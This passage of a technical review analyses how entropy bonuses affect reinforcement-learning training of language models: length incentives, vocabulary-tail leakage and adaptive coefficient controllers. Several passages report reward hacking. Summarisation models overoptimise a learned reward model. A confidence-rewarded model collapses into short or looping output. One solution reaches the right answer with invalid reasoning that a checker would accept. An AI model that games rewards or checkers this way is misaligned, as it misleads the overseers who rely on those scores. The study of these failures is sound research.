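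When the bonus is averaged over tokens, extra text can reduce it. If a response of 1,000 tokens averages 0.3 nats per token and the model adds 500 tokens that average 0.1, the summed entropy rises from 300 to 350 nats, but the average falls from 0.3 to 0.23. The averaged bonus therefore doesn't reward padding a response with predictable phrases, though it still rewards padding with high-entropy text.

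A length-divided bonus can also favour longer responses indirectly, if they tend to have higher average entropy. *PEAR* (2025) found a consistent positive correlation between average entropy and response length across several families of reasoning models and four mathematics benchmarks. The correlation was especially clear among models of different sizes in the same family. But it may not hold among the responses GRPO compares, which come from one model and answer the same problem. For example, the correlation could arise because harder problems produce responses that are both longer and less certain.

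An experiment with the opposite incentive suggests that the indirect effect can be large. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for confidence instead of correct answers. They tried four measures of confidence, including negative average entropy, all divided by response length. Responses nevertheless shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. A comparison model trained with GRPO on correct answers still wrote about 5,300.

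Their explanation is that shorter responses earn higher confidence scores. If so, dividing by length did not make the reward independent of length. However, the experiment does not prove that rewarding uncertainty would lengthen responses by a similar amount. The model had no task reward to keep it reasoning, and as its responses collapsed in length, they also became more repetitive and used fewer words associated with reasoning.

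Dividing by length also leaves the GRPO problem in place. If four correct responses have average entropies of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 nats, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whatever the coefficient. The model no longer gets a direct reward for length, but a difference of 0.02 nats now counts about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the policy becomes uniform, 95% of responses will still reach an 8,192-token limit.

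Dividing the summed bonus by something that grows more slowly than length would bring back much of the incentive to write long responses. *ERR+* (2026) rewards drops in entropy during a response and compares three ways to adjust that reward for length. Without adjustment, long responses score well merely by accumulating drops, while dividing by the number of tokens penalises hard problems that need a long solution. The paper adopts division by the logarithm of the length. That may suit a reward for occasional drops, but it would not make an entropy bonus neutral to length. At 0.2 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would still receive a bonus 7.5 times as large as one of 1,000.

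Developers could instead subtract a fixed amount from the entropy of each token, so that an average token adds nothing to the bonus. Yu and colleagues did this in SACZero, a version of SAC that subtracts a moving average from the entropy reward. If a language model's entropy averages 0.2 nats per token, subtracting 0.2 from each would remove the average gain from extra length. Subtracting the maximum of 11.93 would heavily penalise every further token, and the bonus would favour stopping at once.

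SACZero solved the five-position task and did well on the ordinary walking task. On a harder walking course with obstacles and pits, it did worse than SACLite, which has no entropy in its reward. Yu and colleagues conclude that an entropy reward can distract the agent from the task even when it no longer gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode.

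## The view that the damage comes from the vocabulary tail

Models trained with a loss-form entropy bonus have still broken down, even though this form gives no credit for later entropy. A rival explanation is that the damage starts with the choice of individual tokens. At most positions only a few tokens make sense, but entropy is highest when all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. A bonus can therefore move probability onto tokens that don't fit. Sampling eventually selects one of them, and the model has to continue from there.

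### How little probability it takes

*TRE*, short for Trust Region Entropy, calls the movement of probability to nonsensical tokens "tail leakage". Flattening the distribution raises the probability of each one only slightly, but the vocabulary holds about 150,000 of them, and the small increases add up.

Suppose that one token has a probability of 98.85% and the other 152,063 share the remaining 1.15% equally, so that each has a probability of about one in 13 million. The most likely token contributes 0.011 nats of entropy and the rest contribute 0.189, for a total of 0.20 nats. A 95-to-5 split between two sensible words has the same entropy, so a value of 0.2 nats doesn't distinguish uncertainty between sensible words from probability spread across the vocabulary tail.

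If the 1.15% went to one sensible alternative instead, entropy would be 0.063 nats. Spreading it over the whole vocabulary gives about three times the bonus for the same loss of probability from the most likely token. Jiang and colleagues say this is why their model drifted towards the uniform distribution. With so many tokens and such concentrated starting probabilities, they argue, flattening brings "disproportionately large entropy gains".

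### Why one bad token matters

If $\epsilon$ is the total probability of nonsensical tokens at each position, the chance that a response of $T$ tokens contains none of them is

$$(1-\epsilon)^T .$$

*TRE* uses this formula to calculate the chance that a chain of reasoning survives. With a leak of 1.15%, that chance is about 31% over 100 tokens and about 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 tokens.

Much smaller leaks also matter in long responses. Half of all 8,192-token responses will contain no tail tokens only if the leak is at most 0.0085% per token. A leak of that size adds about 0.002 nats to the average entropy, too little to notice on a curve that hovers around 0.2.

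The formula treats every stray token as fatal. *TRE* defends this by contrasting language models with grid-worlds, simple tasks in which an agent moves around a grid and can often recover from a bad action. In a chain of reasoning, one semantic error often invalidates everything after it. But a model can sometimes recover from an odd word, which makes the problem appear at longer response lengths without removing it. If only one stray token in ten were fatal, a 1.15% leak would leave about 32% of 1,000-token responses without a fatal token, and that share would not fall to 1 in 100,000 until responses reached 10,000 tokens.

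The formula also assumes that the leak is the same at every position. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may grow along the response in a "chain reaction", with uncertainty at one position causing more at the next. This is plausible, since a nonsensical token gives the model less useful context for predicting the next one. But it can't fully explain their damaged model, whose distribution was already nearly uniform at the first token, where no earlier mistake could have affected it.

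### An experiment with different token limits

If leakage causes the damage, the same entropy coefficient should do more harm in longer responses. *TRE* tests this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on MATH and Countdown. It uses coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 under different token limits and compares each run with one that had no bonus.

With short limits, 512 tokens on MATH and 32 on Countdown, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy. On MATH, the benefit disappeared as the limit grew, and from 4,096 tokens upwards all three coefficients lowered accuracy. On Countdown at 512 tokens, even a coefficient of 0.0001 no longer helped, and 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero. That is worse than the 2.54% the original model scored before any reinforcement learning.

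The tail explanation predicts the change from gain to loss with the smaller coefficients. The size of the losses with the largest coefficient is harder to interpret. That coefficient lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, but accuracy without a bonus also rose with the limit, so there was more to lose. The largest coefficient may have ruined the model at both limits.

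With a coefficient of 0.001, scores changed little at the longest limits. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points on MATH and 0.92 on Countdown, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.14 and 0.22. *TRE* concludes that valid reasoning becomes "statistically impossible" in long responses when the bonus covers the full vocabulary. This conclusion fits the run with a coefficient of 0.01, but not these results, which could easily be chance differences between runs.

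The survival formula can explain bad training samples, but it can't directly explain lower test scores unless the leak was enormous. Training sampled from the full distribution, whereas the tests used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability at each position. A leak of 1.15% would never have reached a test response, so it could have lowered test scores only indirectly, by spoiling the responses from which the model learned.

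Shen's test sampling may explain why scores held up when entropy exploded. The tests sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens further. The modified bonus used in training ignored the least probable tokens, but in Shen's main settings it still covered at least two-thirds of the vocabulary. A small amount of probability spread over many unlikely tokens could therefore have raised entropy during training without affecting the test scores.

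### Which tokens gained probability

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus an entropy bonus, training on mathematics problems with a token limit of 8,192. They looked at words that can open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait" and "however", and at words that were out of place in the problems, such as "cost" and "fine".

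With GRPO alone, the model sampled the useful words less often when their probability was low. The entropy bonus did not fix this. It made the model sample more irrelevant words at low probability, and performance collapsed sooner than without a bonus. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bonus added noise instead of useful exploration.

This is more direct evidence of leakage than an entropy curve, because it shows which words the model produced. The classification is rough, though, since "cost" is a reasonable word to use in a problem about prices. The comparison also doesn't show that the irrelevant words caused the collapse, because an overly flat distribution could have caused both.

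A more direct test is to change only which tokens the bonus covers. In the AIME 2024 comparison by Hu and colleagues, a bonus restricted to the most probable tokens gave 58.13%, slightly above the score without a bonus and 4.9 points above the score with a bonus over the full vocabulary, as expected if the tail causes the harm. However, the 4.9-point gap equals only about one and a half problems, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs. Neither 58.13% nor the full-vocabulary score is a possible average over the stated eight attempts per problem, though both are possible with 32.

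### How much reward a bonus can cost

Shen approaches the problem from theory. Proposition 2 limits how far a model trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best possible task reward. It applies to the idealised model with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. In the notation used here,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{g^2}{2\alpha C} \;+\; \alpha\,\big(T\log|V| - \log N\big).$$

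Here $g$ is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops, $C$ depends on the policy, $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient, $T$ is the token limit, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $N$ is the number of responses that earn the best possible reward.

The first term accounts for unfinished training. It is proportional to $g^2$, whereas the corresponding bound without a bonus is proportional to $g$, so the bonus is an advantage when the remaining gradient is small.

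The second term remains even if training is perfect. It comes from comparing a policy that spreads its probability evenly over the $N$ best responses, with entropy $\log N$, to one that samples uniformly from the vocabulary at every position, with the maximum entropy of $T \log |V|$. Moving away from the first policy can add at most the difference between these two entropies, so the optimal policy loses at most $\alpha$ times that difference in task reward. Shen calls this the entropy bias. It grows with vocabulary size and response length, and shrinks when many responses are equally good.

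With Shen's own settings, a coefficient of 0.002 and a token limit of 3,072, and one correct response, the bias term is

$$0.002 \times 3{,}072 \times 11.93 \approx 73 .$$

A correct answer earns 1, so the model can lose at most 1, and a bound of 73 is consistent with any loss, including none. The coefficient would have to be under 0.000027 to bring the term below 1. The first term is no more informative for a language model, because $C$ includes the square of the smallest token probability and shrinks as the number of possible partial responses grows.

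The assumption of a single correct response is also the worst case. If the checker reads only the final answer, $N$ becomes extremely large. When the answer and the end token take up 16 tokens and any tokens can come before them, the bias term falls from 73 to 0.38. But even this much tighter bound allows the policy to write random tokens before the answer.

Shen illustrates the role of sparse correct answers with a synthetic task. An agent chooses one of 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 of them earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. Averaged over 20 runs, an entropy bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 best actions, but not when there were 5 or 1. Shen searched for the best coefficient in each case, so a poorly chosen coefficient is unlikely to explain why the bonus didn't help in the last two cases.

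The experiment supports the claim that an entropy bonus is inefficient when good actions are rare, but it provides little evidence about how a working language model breaks down. The agent started with about 11.0 of a possible 11.5 nats of entropy, close to the state in which the worst language-model runs ended. Each attempt was also only one step long, so a bad choice could not affect later text.

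### How strongly the bonus pushes on the tail

Hu and colleagues try to measure the pressure on unlikely tokens. When a token's probability $p$ changes slightly, its contribution to entropy changes at a rate of $-(1+\log p)$. This rate grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It is 5.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 19.7 for one in a billion.

Their Proposition 1 adds up the factors for all tokens below a threshold $\delta$. No more than $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more, because the total would exceed 1. At least $|V| - 1/\delta$ tokens must therefore lie below the threshold, and when $\delta$ is less than about 0.37, each has a factor of at least $|1+\log\delta|$. The sum, which they call Total Tail Instability, satisfies

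$$\mathrm{TTI} \;\ge\; \Big(|V| - \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1+\log\delta\big| .$$

For a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and a threshold of one in a thousand, at least 151,064 tokens are in the tail and the sum is at least 892,000. The sum grows in proportion to vocabulary size.

Hu and colleagues note that their sum measures pressure "in probability space", as if training could adjust each probability directly. In practice, training changes the model's parameters, which generally has little effect on a tail token's probability. The optimiser, limits on gradient size and safeguards against numerical error also affect the update. Hu and colleagues say they are not claiming that training must diverge.

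They also argue that the misdirected pressure grows with response length, because the bonus applies at every token. But their objective sums the task term over tokens too, so a longer response increases both sums. Length alone therefore does not change the balance between the two terms at any one position.

The pressure looks very different when measured on the model's logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. For a single position with no task reward, a lemma in Shen's proofs gives the effect of the bonus on a token's logit as

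$$-p\,(\log p + H),$$

multiplied by the coefficient. The extra factor of $p$ matters more than the logarithm. At an entropy of 0.2 nats, the push on a token with a probability of one in a billion is 0.00000002, which is negligible. At one in 100,000 it is 0.00011, some 5,500 times as large. By Hu and colleagues' measure, the rarer token is under almost twice as much pressure.

A healthy model is therefore fairly well protected at first. Suppose that two sensible words have probabilities close to 95% and 5%, and that each of the other 152,062 tokens has a probability of one in a billion. The bonus's pushes on the logits add to zero, so the downward push on the likelier word equals the total upward push on the other tokens. The second word gets about 98% of this upward push and the tail about 2%. If each tail token rises to one in ten million, the tail as a whole still has only 1.5% of the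 probability but gets about 65% of the upward push.

The task reward is poorly suited to countering this growth because it changes the probability of sampled tokens, while a bonus calculated over the full vocabulary acts on every token at every position. A batch of 1,024 responses with 8,000 tokens each has about 8 million positions. With a 1.15% leak, about 94,000 of these hold stray tokens, which is fewer than one per vocabulary item. The model can still learn to avoid stray tokens in general, because its parameters affect many tokens and contexts at once, but it gets very few examples of any particular mistake.

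### Why the breakdown can be sudden

These points suggest how a run can look stable for a long time and then fail within a few dozen steps. This explanation is an inference, because the experiments have not traced the process from start to finish.

The damage begins with slow, unnoticed growth in the probability of tail tokens. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so when the bonus lowers the favourite's logit, every other token becomes more likely by the same percentage, even if its own logit barely moves. For tail tokens, this indirect effect is larger than the bonus's direct push on their logits. In the example of the 95-to-5 split, the downward push on the favourite is 0.14, more than a thousand times the upward push on a token with a probability of one in 100,000. Unless the task reward cancels the effect, the tail's probability compounds at a steady percentage rate.

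The damage then appears late because a response's chance of containing no stray token depends on the leak multiplied by the response length. In an invented example, the leak starts at one in a million per token and doubles every ten steps, and responses have 1,000 tokens. The model would solve half of the problems if no stray token appeared, but any stray token makes the response fail. GRPO samples 16 responses per problem.

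| Training step | Leak per token | Entropy added by the leak (nats) | Responses with no stray token | Groups with only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.003% | 0.0007 | 97% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.02 | 36% | 4% |
| 110 | 0.20% | 0.04 | 13% | 34% |
| 120 | 0.41% | 0.08 | 2% | 88% |
| 130 | 0.82% | 0.15 | 0.03% | 99.8% |

Nothing seems to happen for the first 50 steps. Between steps 100 and 120, the share of groups without a correct answer rises from 4% to 88%, although the leak grows at the same rate throughout.

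The last column matters because every advantage in such a group is zero, and Jin and colleagues note that tokens with zero advantage do not contribute to the gradient. The task reward then no longer counteracts the bonus, which continues to raise entropy. From this point, the leak could grow faster than assumed in the table.

Wrong answers may add to the problem before the signal disappears. Jin and colleagues point out that a negative advantage tends to lower the probability of likely tokens the model sampled and raise the probability of unlikely tokens it did not sample. In a group with one correct answer and 15 wrong ones, most responses have this effect, though the correct answer has a much larger advantage and has the opposite effect.

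The logit formula and the survival formula are mathematical results, and the zero advantages follow from the definition of GRPO. But the argument also assumes that the leak compounds steadily in a real network. A network can't adjust each logit separately, and it may spread probability more quickly or more slowly than the idealised model. The curves from the runs described earlier mostly show entropy and test scores. To check the argument, a developer would need to record the total probability of the tail and the share of groups with only wrong answers, and see whether both rise before entropy explodes.

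The Skywork-OR1 runs suggest that entropy can explode even without the loss of the reward signal. Entropy exploded in four of the five runs in He and colleagues' coefficient test. If they also filtered out groups with identical rewards in that test, the remaining groups always contained some task signal. Compounding growth could still explain those failures.

### Why stray tokens might look multilingual

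A leak could also produce mixed-language text without a complete breakdown. In an English solution, the tail includes nearly all of the foreign-script tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, along with fragments of words and code. If a 1.15% leak were spread evenly over the vocabulary, the model would sample a stray token about once every 87 tokens, and many of these would be foreign characters or meaningless fragments in otherwise normal English.

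In practice, the probability that leaks into the tail is unlikely to spread evenly, especially at first. If every unlikely token's probability grows by the same percentage, the tokens that started out more probable stay ahead. In an English solution, these are probably English words that fit the grammar but not the argument, like the "cost" and "fine" that Huang and colleagues observed. Foreign scripts would then become common only later, as the distribution becomes nearly uniform.

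None of the results above includes a count of generated tokens by language or script, so it is still a prediction that a leak would look multilingual. Counting these tokens in responses saved during training would be an easy test. The test would need a comparison run without an entropy bonus, because a multilingual model may switch languages for other reasons. It would also need a separate count of out-of-place English words, which might increase first.

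## Whether high entropy lengthens responses, and by which route

If a summed entropy bonus rewards length directly, responses can grow while per-token entropy stays the same, and a loss-form bonus should not have this effect. If the damage instead comes from the vocabulary tail, per-token entropy has to rise first, which any form of bonus can cause. Longer responses are then a possible side effect.

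### Four possible routes

High entropy and long responses could go together for at least four reasons:

- The bonus rewards each extra token, as the summed reward form does.
- The bonus makes the end token less likely once the answer is complete.
- The model is less certain of its reasoning, so it checks more, tries more alternatives and repairs more mistakes before it answers. Shen suggests something like this for the long, repetitive responses in the run with the modified bonus.
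- Hard problems make a model both less certain and more long-winded, and the bonus has nothing to do with it.

Small changes at the end token can have large effects. Suppose that a model that misses its chance to stop writes another 200 tokens before it gets the next one. If the end token has probability $p$ each time, the model writes on average

$$200 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

extra tokens. That is 11 tokens when $p$ is 0.95, 200 when it is 0.5, and 1,800 when it is 0.1.

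A drop in the end token's probability at one position barely changes a response's average entropy. If only one other token is possible there, a drop from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the entropy at that position from 0.20 to 0.69 nats, which adds only 0.0005 nats to the average over 1,000 tokens. A run could therefore produce much longer responses with no visible change in its entropy curve.

### Removing the reward for length

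Dividing the entropy bonus by response length blocks the most direct route to longer responses. Çağatan and Akgün did this in their summarisation experiments, but training still often failed.

The experiments used open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained models' summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries. The typical failure was overoptimisation, in which a model scores higher on the learned reward without writing better summaries.

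The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the coefficient:

| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | Rapid overoptimisation at every coefficient |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001 | Stable, with a better win rate than before training |
| 2.8 billion | 0.0000001 and 0.00000005 | Overoptimisation at every coefficient, no better than before training |
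| 6.9 billion | 0.000001 | Overoptimisation |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0000001 | Stable |

For the smallest model, the entropy reward shrank during the stable runs and grew during the overoptimised ones. The bonus doesn't explain why the stable runs succeeded, because the model did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero.

Length cannot explain the failures either, because the 53-token limit kept responses short. For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether a length-divided bonus would lengthen responses under a higher limit.

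Dividing by length still leaves a reward for improbable text. A token with a probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats, which adds 0.26 nats to the average surprise of a 53-token summary and 1.38 to that of a 10-token one. The divided reward can therefore even favour short summaries with odd words. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a KL penalty grows as the model drifts from its reference copy and pulls it back, whereas the entropy reward grows as the model's own summaries become less probable, with nothing to counteract it.

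Their best evidence that the entropy reward contributed to the failures comes from reversing its sign. At the higher learning rate, the smallest model trained stably when they penalised entropy with a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1. With 0.05, its win rate was competitive with that of a model trained with a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed, stalling with small penalties and overoptimising with larger ones, so rewarding entropy can't be the whole cause at that size.

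A difference in scaling weakens the comparison with the KL penalty. According to their settings, Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by length but not the KL term, although they write that the two kinds of run differ only in whether the extra term refers to another model. With both coefficients at 0.05, one nat of total KL lowers the objective by 0.05, while one nat of total surprise in a 53-token summary raises it by about 0.001. The KL runs therefore had a much stronger restraint as well as a reference model.

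A model can also exploit a learned reward without an entropy bonus. The reported zero-coefficient result comes from the lower learning rate, where training was stable anyway, so a zero-coefficient run at the higher rate would be more informative. That run might be too unconstrained, since this was the reported problem with the weakest entropy penalty, 0.01. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain the odd position of the middle-sized model.

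These runs show that dividing by length is not enough to make a reward-form bonus safe. They only weakly support the tail explanation, because rising surprise could come from nonsensical tokens or from fluent summaries that exploit the reward model.

### The correlation between entropy and length

*PEAR* found the broadest evidence that average entropy and response length are correlated. However, each data point is a separate model, and differences in size and training could affect both quantities.

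Even among responses to the same problem, a correlation between entropy and length would not show that high entropy lengthens responses. An early mistake in a response may increase both.

Length and average entropy can also correlate because longer responses contain a larger share of thinking tokens. *PEAR* found higher entropy in the thinking phase, where the model works on the problem, than in the final answer. Suppose thinking averages 0.4 nats per token and a 500-token final answer averages 0.1. A response with 1,000 tokens of thinking then averages 0.30 nats per token, and one with 7,500 averages 0.38, although the entropy within each phase is the same.

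*PEAR* also includes an intervention, which is stronger evidence. Its training method lowers the reward for a correct answer by however much average entropy in the thinking phase exceeds average entropy in the final answer. After training on 7,473 school mathematics problems, average response length fell by 37.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 59.4% for Qwen3-4B. Under plain GRPO, the reductions were 10.6% and 11.8%. Average accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original models' accuracy.

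So a reward for lower entropy can shorten responses, even when it averages entropy over tokens. But the method may have worked by favouring responses that were already short, rather than by reducing the model's uncertainty so that it stopped sooner. The original models already solved 86% to 96% of the test problems from the same dataset, so many training groups probably contained only correct answers. In those groups, GRPO would have scaled up small differences in the entropy penalty into full-sized advantages. If the shorter responses had lower thinking entropy, training would have favoured them for that reason alone.

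The result also does not establish the reverse effect. A penalty can remove checks that a model already makes, but a bonus has to make the model write something new, which could be another check or a wrong word.

### Long responses with almost no entropy

Responses can reach the token limit when training lowers entropy. In their programming study, Jin and colleagues rewarded a model for low token entropy instead of correct answers. Most variants of the experiment ended in very short responses, but when they used each batch for three rounds of updates instead of one, the average response grew to about 8,174 tokens, just under the limit of 8,192. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and then fell to 8.3%.

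The model's average surprise per token, which the study calls trajectory entropy, had fallen to about 0.007 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 99.3% for a chosen token. A second run rewarded a large gap between the two most likely tokens. By the end, its responses were also close to the length limit, at about 8,150 tokens, and its trajectory entropy was 0.014 nats.

Repetition is the most likely explanation, since copied text is easy to predict. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens averaging 0.5 nats of entropy, then fills the remaining 7,192 with a loop averaging 0.001. The average for the whole response falls from 0.5 to 0.06 nats, so a reward for low average entropy favours the loop. Stopping before any difficult reasoning also lowers the average, which could explain why similar rewards produced both very short and very long responses. Because the reward did not depend on correctness,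 the model was not penalised for failing to finish.

The study's main results and an appendix conflict on the default run, which used one round of updates per batch. In the main results, responses had become very short by step 100 under all four confidence rewards. In the appendix, responses under the token-entropy reward grew from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens by step 160. The results for the runs with three rounds do not conflict, so the counterexample does not depend on which account of the default run is right.

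Responses can reach the length limit because entropy has exploded or because the model is stuck in a loop. A developer needs the entropy curve to tell which has happened, since the two failures call for opposite corrections. Reducing an entropy bonus may stop an explosion, but it wouldn't fix a loop and could make the loop harder to leave.

### When longer responses contain more reasoning

Longer responses can also be a sign that training is working. *Reasoning with Exploration* argues this using a method that adds a term to each token's advantage, proportional to the token's entropy and capped at half the advantage's magnitude. When the term reaches its cap, an advantage of 1 in a correct response becomes 1.5, and an advantage of −1 in a wrong response becomes −0.5. The gradient calculation treats entropy as a constant, so the update does not directly push entropy up.

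After step 1,000, responses kept getting longer with this method, while those from GRPO alone became slightly shorter. At step 2,000, entropy was 0.17 nats with this method and 0.34 with GRPO alone. This method's responses were also longer than those from the run with an ordinary entropy bonus, where entropy spiked after step 1,500. Of the three runs, the one with the lowest entropy had the longest responses, so high average entropy can't have lengthened them.

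Compared with GRPO alone, the model used more words that connect steps of an argument and checked its work more often. Its repetition rate was similar, so the extra text was not simply repetition. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on four mathematics benchmarks. The method also scored higher than the ordinary entropy bonus on three of them, but lower on AIME 2024 (12.6% against 16.0%).

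These gains are weak evidence of what an entropy bonus does. Before the cap, the added term depends only on the preceding text, so it cancels out on average over the tokens the model might choose next. Any lasting effect must come from the cap, the 16 updates made with each batch, or random variation in which tokens the model sampled.

The paper's main example also shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of useful reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers that add up to 30, with 9 as the only mode and an integer median that is not in the list. The model trained with GRPO alone gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens. With the added term, the model gave the correct answer, 236, in 3,023 tokens, and the paper describes this solution as more "mathematically rigorous".

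The model's list was 1, 1, 2, 7, 9 and 10. Its mode is 1 and its median is 4.5, so it breaks two of the three conditions. The list 5, 7, 9 and 9 meets all three and happens to have the same sum of squares, so an automatic checker would give the response full marks.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, propose two methods that give uncertain tokens more credit in correct responses and confident tokens a larger penalty in wrong ones. Entropy fell early in training and then recovered, and responses became longer, which they too interpret as a sign of more thorough and diverse reasoning.

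Their accuracy results make it unlikely that the extra text was mostly empty. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% with GTPO, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 21.2% for DAPO. GTPO also didn't reward length the way a summed bonus does, because its bonus depends on how a token's entropy compares with that of other correct responses at the same position. Once only one correct response is still running, its bonus no longer depends on how uncertain the model is.

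Tan and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens and penalized unusually long ones, using a rule that depended on how often the model solved the problem. The increase in length could therefore reflect that rule, the entropy weighting or better reasoning on hard problems. Doubling the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the performance of GRPO-S, their method that scores whole responses.

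Other results show that better performance does not require longer responses. When Jin and colleagues trained on correct answers using GRPO, three rounds of updates with a different clipping setting raised accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%. Responses were about 3,600 tokens long instead of 5,300, and trajectory entropy was 0.66 instead of 0.92.

### Separating useful length from empty length

Average response length can rise because typical responses get longer or because more responses run to the token limit. If 2% of responses reach a limit of 8,192 tokens and the rest are 2,000 tokens long, the average is 2,124. If the share at the limit rises to 20%, the average rises 52% to 3,238, even though the other responses are still 2,000 tokens long. Developers therefore need to record the share of truncated responses and the length of correct answers separately.

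The length of correct answers can mislead too, because the token limit removes the longest attempts. A better measure is the position at which the model first states the correct answer. Text after that point may help the model confirm the answer, but it can't have helped find it. Developers can also stop responses at several points, ask for an answer each time, and see whether accuracy rises with the amount of reasoning. They would also need to check the steps in a sample of correct responses to catch cases like the list of integers.

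*PEAR* removed tokens from finished reasoning in a related test. When Qwen3-4B received only the 80% or 60% of thinking tokens with the lowest entropy, its accuracy stayed the same or improved. With 40% or fewer, accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that a model can often do without the high-entropy tokens once it has a solution, though it doesn't show that the model could have found the solution without them.

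### An experiment to tell the routes apart

The most informative experiment would compare four runs with the same starting model, problems and token limit. One run would have no bonus, and the others would use a loss-form bonus, a summed reward-form bonus and a reward-form bonus divided by length. Developers would adjust the three coefficients during training to keep entropy equal across the three bonus runs. They would measure entropy early in the response, such as over the first 500 tokens, because later padding would distort the average.

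The runs should not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because doing so could cancel the coefficient in both reward forms. Developers would need to repeat each run several times and also test a second, higher token limit. Besides length, they would record the share of truncated responses, the length of correct answers, the position of the first final answer, the total probability of the vocabulary tail, and the end token's probability immediately after a complete answer. Averaging the end token's probability over the whole response would be useless, since that token should be very unlikely in the middle of a sentence.

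The routes predict different results:

| Route | Response length at equal entropy | End token after a complete answer | First final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each extra token | Longest with the summed reward form | Least likely with the summed reward form | May come later |
| Flatter choice at the end token | Longer with all three bonuses | Less likely with all three | At the usual point |
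| More doubt during reasoning | Longer with all three bonuses | As likely as before | Later |
| Hard problems | The same with and without a bonus | As likely as before | At the usual point |

More than one route could operate at once. If all three bonuses lengthened responses but the summed reward form lengthened them most, the extra increase would measure the effect of rewarding length. If the tail's probability grew before accuracy fell, that would support the tail explanation, regardless of how length changed.

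The published curves discussed here show entropy and length, but not the end token's probability. Developers with a damaged model could test the end-token route without retraining. They would generate new responses from that model, replacing the end token's probability at each position with the one the original model assigns after the same text, and rescaling the other tokens' probabilities so that the total is one. If responses returned to their normal length, the lower chance of stopping was responsible. If they stayed long, the cause could be the text itself, because even the original model may give the end token a low probability in a response that no longer makes sense.

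## The view that an adaptive controller makes the bonus safe

None of the constant coefficients that He and colleagues tested kept entropy steady. An adaptive controller instead measures entropy during training and changes the coefficient to keep entropy near a target. If the problem is that the coefficient is fixed, the bonus itself is sound and only needs regular adjustment.

Adaptive entropy controllers predate their use on language models. A widely used version of SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), the algorithm from the simulated-robot experiments, automatically adjusts its entropy coefficient, called the temperature. It raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above the target. This adjustment let SAC learn the five-position task, where a constant coefficient had failed, but it did not remove the incentive to prolong episodes.

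### Why one coefficient may not fit a whole run

Small imbalances add up over hundreds of steps. Suppose the task reward lowers entropy by 0.002 nats per step early in training and by 0.0005 later, while a constant bonus raises it by 0.001 throughout. Entropy first falls by 0.001 nats per step, then rises by 0.0005 per step, or 0.2 nats over 400 steps. A larger bonus would prevent the early fall but speed up the later rise.

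The best coefficient also seems to depend on how hard the problems are. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four constant coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1. On a mixture of competition problems, larger coefficients improved accuracy and made responses longer, up to a point. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, larger coefficients lowered accuracy.

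With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both datasets and average response length rose sharply. This is some of the most direct evidence that a large entropy bonus lengthens responses. Zhang and colleagues' bonus averages entropy over the response, so a longer response did not automatically earn a larger bonus. The lengths are averages, so we can't tell from them how many responses reached the token limit.

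### Skywork-OR1's rule

The controller that He and colleagues built for Skywork-OR1 keeps a stored coefficient, $c_k$, which starts at zero. At each training step $k$, it measures the average token entropy $e_k$ of the responses the model has just written, and compares it with a target entropy of 0.2:

$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + 0.005 & \text{if } e_k < 0.2\\ c_k - 0.005 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2\end{cases} \qquad\quad \alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le 0.2\\ 0 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2\end{cases}$$

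Training uses the coefficient $\alpha_k$, which equals the stored coefficient when entropy is at or below the target and zero when entropy is above it. The stored coefficient does not change if entropy is exactly 0.2.

The table traces the rule over ten steps with invented entropies. The last column shows what would happen if the software never let the stored coefficient fall below zero.

| Step | Entropy | Stored coefficient | Coefficient used | Coefficient used, with a floor at zero |
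|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
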